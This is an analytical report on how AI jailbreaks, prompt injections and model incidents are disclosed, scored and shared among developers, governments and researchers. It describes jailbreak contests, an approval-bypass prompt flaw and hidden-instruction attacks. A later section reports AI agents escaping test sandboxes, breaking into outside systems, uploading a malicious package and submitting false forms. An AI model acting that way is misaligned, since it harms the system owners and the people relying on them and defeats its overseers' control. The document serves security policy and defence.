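A success in a contest is usually one forbidden action in a simulation, whereas a real crime often takes many steps. Cybersecurity Dive's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* describes a campaign that the security company CrowdStrike observed against health organisations in Argentina. The hackers had one Claude Code agent supervise another, gave the agents modified hacking tools, and breached at least 15 organisations. A hospital would learn little about such a campaign from a list of winning contest prompts. Contests are better for comparing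 models and measuring transfer than for showing how often criminals use jailbreaks or how much harm results.

### Getting the same result twice

A clearinghouse must first confirm that a reported flaw is real, which is often straightforward for software. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can exploit software, packages each of its 40 vulnerabilities with the affected program and an attack that reproduces the flaw.

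An AI model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and then fail. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the researchers describe the success rate only as 50% or more. An attack that works one time in ten will fail ten tests in a row about 35% of the time, so a clearinghouse could reject a genuine report after ten tests. A useful report would state how many times the finder tried the attack and how many times it worked.

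The model may also have changed since the finder tested it. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls a score for Fable 5 with its safeguards on "a moving target", because Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time. Software can change too, but an old copy of Log4j will still have the flaw years later. Outsiders may be unable to reach an old version of a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's computers, so the finder needs to record the date and save the full conversation.

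People may agree that a model produced a particular answer but disagree about whether it shows a flaw. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, and that a true jailbreak would have to get past its separate safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. There was no such dispute over Log4Shell, because a logging library is not supposed to run an attacker's code.

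### Whether a repair stops the next attack

Amazon researchers found another way around Fable 5's safeguards that June, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts more harmless coding requests than before. A good software patch removes a flaw without this kind of ongoing disruption to users.

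The 99% applies only to the technique that Amazon reported and does not show how well the classifier stops new ones. Tests on old attacks can give some idea of progress. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays for jailbreaks, reran jailbreaks from its catalogue on successive Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the test was finished. 0DIN offers a scanner for tests like these, so it benefits if developers think they need one.

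An old attack that fails on a new model may just not suit that model. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody in the contest had tried to beat Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. The contest also included Meta's SecAlign 70B, which was trained specifically to resist hidden instructions. It belonged to the generally less robust open-weight group, although it might have done worse without that training. Dziemian and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Nasr and others, in which attackers who adapted their methods to each defence easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

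Automated tests can miss attacks for the same reason. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in which FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, had found none. Davies leads a team that has tested models for most of the leading developers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he reported that the team had found universal jailbreaks in every model it had tested, though finding them had become much harder.

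Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how hard a successful prompt is to find, which developers can change. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. The extra attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

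Incomplete repairs make it harder to decide when to publish a flaw's details. Once a software patch exists, attackers can use those details only against people who have not installed it. A jailbreak's details may still help attackers after the repair, if a variation gets past the new classifier. How often this happens is disputed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, sending a rival a few examples privately could protect it from many attacks, and publication could follow sooner.

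### Who can install the repair

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 on its own service, so every user had the new classifier as soon as access returned, and the school with one part-time technician had nothing to install. When someone finds a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developers whose models are affected therefore need to know most urgently. Deployers mainly need notice when they should take precautions before the repair, or when the repair will block some of their users' harmless requests.

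The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Many attackers would not need to retrain it. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the two best did so less than 1% of the time.

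An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model has no natural end, because some people will keep running the old version indefinitely. The embargo can still give honest deployers time to add a filter or switch models, but only if someone tells them about the flaw. Nobody has a list of who has downloaded a model, and there was no such list of Log4j users.

Deployers can also limit the damage from hidden instructions without changing the model. A hospital can stop its assistant from sending records outside the organisation, even if an email contains instructions to send them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs like this, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it. Because deployers decide what their agents may do, they need warnings about prompt injection even when the developer is working on a repair.

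### What a description gives away

The text of a jailbreak is often a working exploit, unlike a description of a software flaw. Anyone who can copy and paste can use it, and it may also work on models the finder never tested. FAR.AI found that the building blocks of some successful attacks were already on public forums and code sites, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. Leaving those building blocks out of a warning would keep them from few attackers.

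Less detailed information can help too. In the 2026 contest, successes against two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants discovered attacks they could reuse with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues therefore described those attacks only in general terms. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave everything to the British and American government institutes that test AI. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model and on no closed model.

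This arrangement protects closed models better than open ones, because no one can centrally repair the copies of Qwen3. The added danger is probably small, since more than half of the rerun attacks already worked on that model. Under the rule as Dziemian and colleagues describe it, Anthropic would receive the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, but other developers would not, even though those attacks worked on their models at least 44% of the time. The two government institutes have the full data and could warn the other developers.

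### Why the CVE format fits some AI flaws

The CVE Program is running a pilot for AI companies that report AI-found vulnerabilities in other people's software. Its requirements show what a good record contains: reproducible evidence, the product identified by its repository or download, and the affected versions in a usable form, such as a range.

Some AI flaws meet these requirements easily. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a record for Strands Agents Tools, Amazon software that companies install to build agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person must approve an action and let an attacker run code on the agent's computer. The record lists versions before 0.8.5 as affected and includes an instruction to upgrade. A scanning tool can check for those versions, as it would for vulnerable versions of Log4j.

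MITRE's list of software weaknesses has a class for flaws of this kind. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows only 29 vulnerabilities in the class, although the public record grew by more than 100,000 entries in 2026 alone. Some of the gap may exist because similar flaws are recorded in other classes, but much of it probably reflects which flaws companies choose to give CVE numbers. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not to problems on its own servers, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks altogether.

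This makes some sense, because a CVE number mostly helps people who have to find and update their own copies of the software. When someone jailbreaks a hosted chatbot, its users have no version to check and nothing to install. But a number would still help a researcher who finds a paragraph of odd-looking text that jailbreaks three companies' chatbots. Without one, the companies cannot easily tell whether they are discussing the same attack, and nobody can look up which of them have fixed it.

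Anyone who assigned such numbers would have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. An attacker can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so a number for each exact text would be almost useless. The studies of both Gray Swan contests grouped successful attacks using software that scores the similarity of two texts, with 1 as the maximum. The 2025 study required a score above 0.9 and the 2026 study one above 0.8, so two attacks could count as separate flaws under the 2025 rule but as the same flaw under the 2026 rule. A numbering body would need to choose one rule and apply it consistently.

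The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer effort, already gives AI flaws their own identification numbers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in the database, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database covers flaws that arise during a model's development but not those that appear once people are using the model, so it would miss many jailbreaks.

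### Severity scores for jailbreaks

Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5 showed why developers and governments want a common measure of severity, which they did not yet have. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies called US officials about the model, and it was offline by the following night. Anthropic later argued that the jailbreak was minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

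Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks with levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level is based on the sum of scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever the other scores are. Staff can raise the final level but not lower it.

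In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could, would be severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, but the vulnerability itself still has a severity score of 10.0. A jailbreak's score therefore needs a date and regular review. The score can also rise, since publishing a secret jailbreak makes it easier to obtain.

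The rule about existing tools is reasonable, but it favours Anthropic's side in the dispute over Amazon's report. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it could not be used to rate the paragraph that explains how to culture a microbe. It also does not count whether a jailbreak works on several developers' models, which a clearinghouse would need to know to decide whom to warn. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, a quarter of the score depends on the share of tested developers whose models are affected. If 0DIN tests five developers' models, a jailbreak gets 2.5 points for affecting all five developers and 0.5 for affecting one. Another 15% of the score depends on the share of models affected, and the rest on how many subjects the jailbreak works for and how dangerous the answers are.

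Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's systems. A developer's score for the technique alone cannot capture that difference, so deployers would have to adjust the score, which most organisations never did for software flaws. Scorers may also disagree, as the Commerce Department's auditors found with software flaws, and the criterion "how far beyond existing tools" leaves at least as much room for judgement.

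Another question is who should own the scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system based on capability gained, scope and ease of use. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these companies would be helping to write the scale for flaws in their own models. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project.

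## How AI companies and governments share flaws and incidents now

The Frontier Model Forum, which proposed the jailbreak ratings Ferreira described, also runs a private exchange where six large developers can warn one another. Government agencies, non-profits and regulators run other channels. Some have years of public records, while others are still only a draft memo or a working group.

### Six developers and a confidential agreement

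The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* outlines a voluntary agreement that all the members signed in March 2025. Only members can take part, and the agreement covers three kinds of information. What the Forum calls "vulnerabilities" are mostly AI flaws, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data. "Threats" covers attempts to break into models or manipulate them, along with the attackers' methods and indicators. "Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that could harm many people, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks.

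ISACs have no close equivalent to this exchange about capabilities, since a bank's report of an attack is mostly about the attacker. A developer that reports a capability is describing its own product, possibly before release, so the agreement limits how members can use what they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, all of which must serve safety or security. These limits are hard to enforce because engineers can't easily forget what they have read about a rival's model.

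The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced in February 2026 that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that this had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document includes any numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The agreement's full text isn't public. One participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, could not work out how, or whether, anyone would enforce the agreement.

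Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. A business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation attacks on their models. If the report is right, the three companies can cooperate against a common threat to their business. They may be less willing to share a jailbreak that embarrasses one of them.

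The agreement allows members to share but doesn't require it, whereas the Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute every day. If a researcher gives one member the paragraph that gets several chatbots to explain how to culture a microbe, that member can send it to the other five. But xAI, which makes Grok, isn't a member, and neither are the developers of the leading Chinese open-weight models. In the contests, attacks that beat strong models often worked on weaker ones too, so companies outside the Forum could use many of its warnings. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

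Antitrust law is another obstacle. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, but its director still asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company had given an agency voluntarily (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). His requests suggest that the Forum's lawyers may not have settled these questions.

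### Keeping warnings apart from legal reports

In May 2026 the Forum advised governments to design sharing schemes so that they don't accidentally trigger reporting duties. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually required by law. Sharing is voluntary and continuous, and often concerns something that hasn't hurt anyone. Slides for a NIST workshop that month state that the Forum plays no part in compulsory reporting.

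Reporting deadlines can discourage developers from sharing early signs of a problem. Suppose a law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident once it knows about one. An engineer notices odd behaviour and wants to ask colleagues at other companies whether they have seen it too. If a regulator could treat the engineer's question as proof that the company knew about an incident, the company's lawyers would want to review it first and might advise against sending it.

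This is a reasonable concern, although the Forum's members would also benefit from having fewer duties to report. Protection for voluntary sharing would go too far if it let a company avoid reporting a serious incident by telling the Forum first. A law can prevent this by basing the duty to report on what happened and what the company knew, whether or not the company shared anything. The engineer's question would then have no effect on whether the company had to report.

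The Forum also warned that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to state a cause they may not have found yet. Europe's rule for software makers deals with this by requiring an early warning first and an explanation later.

### Channels that accept reports from outsiders

Independent researchers and deployers can report AI flaws and incidents to CISA. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), CISA invites AI developers, suppliers and users to report through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the partnership whose members gave CISA unpublished analyses of Log4Shell. Organisations outside the partnership can report by email. The playbook's checklist for reports includes the model's version, the other software involved, the attacker's prompt and the model's response. CISA can then remove names, add its own analysis, and share the result with companies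 and governments as far as the information's Traffic Light label allows.

The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", such as risks to human life, health and the environment. CISA would want to know about hidden text that makes a hospital's AI assistant send out patient records, but the advice on culturing microbes seems to fall outside the playbook's scope. The playbook also confirms that the 2015 Act's legal protection covers information about AI only when it qualifies as a threat indicator or defensive measure. It describes how CISA would handle a report but doesn't give the number of reports CISA has received.

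MITRE, which runs the CVE list, started its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and FS-ISAC. Anyone can submit an incident through a web form. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with organisations it has accepted as members. A bank that joins might learn how an attacker manipulated another bank's fraud detector without learning which bank it was. The initiative is more open than the Forum because deployers can join, but public descriptions of it give much less detail about how much participants exchange than about who may take part. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a free catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, with case studies.

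The AI Incident Database works almost entirely in public. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, launched it in November 2020, and another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a news story or other public account of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors check that the submission fits the database, group accounts of the same event under one number, and publish the entry. The database had more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 from 2024, 56% more than the year before.

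More people used AI and journalists were looking for such stories, so this growth doesn't show that AI systems became 56% more dangerous. The database omits events that no one outside a company hears about, and its entries seldom include enough technical detail for a developer to repair a model. It is better at helping people avoid familiar mistakes. For example, a hospital buying software to transcribe consultations can check whether similar tools have added things that patients never said.

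### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government proposed a more formal body in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would work with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office on an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

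Seven months later, the information-sharing center was still under discussion. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told a conference in February 2026 that officials wanted to set up the relationship with industry properly, so that companies wouldn't feel the need to create a parallel group later. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, a memo with several options was circulating within the government, and Andersen knew of no completion date. By then, the Forum's members had been sharing information among themselves for almost a year.

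In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, questioned the need for a new body. It pointed out that attackers use AI as one tool among many, and that there is no separate ISAC for phishing or malware. The existing centres already discuss AI threats and know how these affect their industries. IT-ISAC argued that officials who have intelligence about such threats can share it through these centres now.

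IT-ISAC is defending its own role, but its argument is convincing for attacks in which criminals use AI against ordinary systems. A bank that receives an AI-written phishing email needs much the same warning as one that receives a human-written one. The argument is weaker for flaws in AI models. A hospital, a bank and a power company may all have built assistants on the same model, and only its developer can retrain it. If each reports a prompt injection to its own centre, the centres' analysts have to compare reports before anyone realises they share a problem. IT-ISAC says the existing centres exchange intelligence through a national council, so they could solve this without a new organisation if they recorded the model and version in each report.

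The proposal is part of a wider dispute about CISA's role. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that urged the government to give AI the same status as energy or banking, with CISA as the lead agency. The White House then put other officials in charge of its next AI project.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Geller noted that CISA was missing from the project (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later the agency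 was still absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller that this could make it harder to work with the companies that run power grids and hospitals (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

In its first action, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It acted after a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

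At that meeting the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Unlike Gold Eagle, this system would cover flaws in the models themselves.

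*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents. The task force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with AI companies for four goals of a non-binding accord they had signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The signatories are SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord includes Grok's developer, which is not in the Forum, but Amazon and Microsoft are not signatories.

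The published plans cover what companies should tell the government but include little about what the government would pass on. A developer also has reason to ask who will read its reports. Intelligence and defence officials help to lead the task force, and the agencies they oversee can exploit flaws as well as repair them. Some developers already have voluntary channels to the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called CAISSI, which tests models. In November, however, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that trusted the centre's technical staff may be less frank if it expects political staff to see the same material.

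The government has also kept some arrangements from the public. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that it met large developers in August to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and had no plan yet to publish the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. They would find it hard to prepare for a review whose rules only their larger rivals had seen.

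### Laws that require incident reports

The EU, California and New York have made some incident reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act has one rule for suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants, and another for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The second rule requires reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice from July 2025 sets fixed deadlines for them. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signing is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

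California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, the New York law closely follows California's definitions. Both laws apply to developers of very large models.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 for the rest | The national market surveillance authority | No automatic publication |
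| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The European Commission's AI Office | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
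| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |

The rule for high-risk systems will have little effect for some time, because an amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

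California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or loss of control over a model, if this kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

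None of these rules would normally require a developer to report the paragraph about microbes when the researcher first finds it, because it hasn't harmed anyone. If criminals used it to make people ill, the developer would have to file a report in Europe within days. In California it might still not have to report a handful of illnesses, depending on whether they counted as harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws mainly require reports of harm that has already happened, so preventing the first case depends on voluntary channels such as the Forum.

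In Europe, deployers will also have duties. A hospital that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system, for example, will have to inform the supplier and the authorities. The supplier will have to warn deployers if it concludes that the product breaks the Act's rules. In California, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. An independent researcher can therefore report an event there even if the developer ignores her, but only if the event is serious enough.

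### What outsiders receive

A deployer or researcher can benefit from a channel without belonging to it. When one Forum member warns another about a jailbreak and the second company improves its safeguards, all the schools that use that company's chatbot are better protected. But the schools can't tell this has happened, and they get no warning if their own filters have the same weakness.

| Channel | What deployers receive | What independent researchers receive | Evidence of actual exchange |
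|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Safer models, if members act on warnings | No direct access | The Forum's own general statements |
| CISA's AI channel | Alerts that CISA chooses to send or publish | Public alerts, and an address for reports | A described process, with no results in the playbook |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anonymised incidents if they become members, free case studies otherwise | Free case studies | Public case studies, but little about exchange among members |
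| AI Incident Database | Every published entry | Every published entry, for their own analysis | More than 1,000 public incidents |
| Proposed AI-ISAC | Warnings through critical sectors, if it opens | Unsettled | A draft memo in February 2026 |
| Task force's reporting system | Unsettled | Unsettled | A plan and progress on standards |
| State laws | Yearly summaries from 2027 | The same summaries | No state summary due before 2027 |

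The channel with the best public evidence therefore holds the least sensitive information. The AI Incident Database can publish everything because nearly all of it was already public. The Forum has good reason to keep the contents of its warnings secret, because it handles working jailbreaks. It could still publish how many warnings members sent, how many companies sent them, and how long recipients took to respond. These totals would help few attackers, and they would let outsiders see whether the exchange was growing or had stalled. The yearly figures for Automated Indicator Sharing did this.

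Independent researchers get the least from private channels, although they supply some of the information. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer has no right to know whether the report reached other developers. Some researchers work under bounty contracts that restrict what they can publish. Researchers who can't see which flaws have already been reported may spend weeks rediscovering one.

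### When models broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then disclosed similar events. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

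Anthropic blamed both the mistake and the models, which it concluded had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, though it was assessing its own models. UK government testers had reported a separate case. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar event, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

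Other developers could immediately use this information to check whether their own test environments had internet access and to search old logs for unexpected connections. They could also stop assuming that a model would hold back if its surroundings looked real. The run of disclosures from July to September suggests that companies may have started looking after hearing about the earlier cases, although journalists or outside researchers could have prompted some of the announcements.

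OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers autonomous behaviour by models. A private warning after the first case could have led the others to check their tests sooner. It isn't public whether anyone sent one, and the companies' announcement dates don't show when they first knew about their incidents.

Some affected organisations learned of incidents months later. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that AI agents made crude attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported this to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. Transluce wasn't confident that the agents came from OpenAI, though they behaved like others it had traced to the company. OpenAI then gave Canadian officials an initial briefing. The government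 said there was no sign of a breach.

Anthropic took up to twelve weeks to disclose a smaller incident. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while doing practice tasks on randomly chosen pages. Anthropic had disclosed this by 10 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police, but staff there could hardly have guessed that it came from an AI company's training. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website it didn't name. This was apparently the visa case that the State Department's spokesman described.

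Constantin reports that companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company may need time to search its logs and confirm what happened, but the owner of an affected system can start its own search as soon as it has a date and an internet address.

The new laws might not have sped up many of these reports. California's law probably didn't cover Anthropic's four break-ins, because they apparently injured nobody and Anthropic found no concealment by the models. The European code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them, but the developer first has to decide that a breach was serious. A failed attack on an archive or a false tip in a spam folder would probably not qualify, though the organisations targeted would still have wanted to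 know.

### The cryptography announcement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AI found these vulnerabilities, but they are not flaws in AI systems. The companies told the US government before issuing the statement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

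They did tell the public what to do. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to these standards, to the first half of 2027. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

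Withholding the details harms defenders less here than it would with most flaws. The replacement standards already exist, and a bank needs to adopt them whatever the weakness is. Much of the work will be finding every program and device that uses the old algorithms, just as companies had to find every program that used Log4j. The bank can start that search without knowing how an attack would work.

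But it can't tell which systems to replace first, and it has to trust the companies' assurance that the danger isn't immediate. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, made this easier by confirming that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency did so without revealing the discovery, much like the trusted intermediary that can help with Arrow's paradox.

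The lack of detail also caused some confusion. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. It also relayed the Financial Times' report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's signatures use a different kind of cryptography, so the Financial Times' report couldn't show whether they were safe.

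Attackers also now know that weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them, which makes an expensive search more attractive. If the two companies found the same weaknesses independently, a third team with a strong enough model might too. The secrecy may therefore delay attackers only for a limited time, and slow organisations will need longer to fix their systems than Anthropic or OpenAI. A school, for example, may have to wait for its suppliers to update browsers, servers and old network equipment.

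The same approach would help much less with a jailbreak. If a developer announced only that someone had found a jailbreak that worked on several chatbots, its rivals would have no ready replacement to install. They would need the text of the jailbreak, or at least enough examples to train a classifier. A school using one of the chatbots could do little except switch it off.

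## Companies that buy and sell knowledge of AI flaws

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can sell it. Some AI developers pay for flaws in their own models, and a few companies pay for flaws in any developer's models. Other companies sell tests of AI systems or filters that block attacks, and need a steady supply of new jailbreaks to keep their products up to date.

| Buyer | What it pays for | Who sees the flaw | What outsiders get |
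|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with a bounty programme, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Flaws in its own products | The developer's staff | A safer model, if the repair works |
| A company that collects flaws, such as Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in many developers' models | Its staff, developers that ask for the report, and possibly its customers | Details at a later date |
| A testing company, such as Gray Swan | Attacks that succeed in its contests | Its staff, and sometimes developers and government institutes | Scores and a few examples |

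Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bounty programmes for client companies, checking reports and dealing with the people who send them. Huntr, a similar platform, focuses on vulnerabilities in the open-source software used to build AI systems.

Few companies that build AI products will pay for a jailbreak. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 such companies. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Where policies took a position, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted jailbreaks. Yet most public incidents involving AI concerned unsafe content, which jailbreaks usually produce. The study covers written policies, and a company may treat reports better or worse than its policy suggests.

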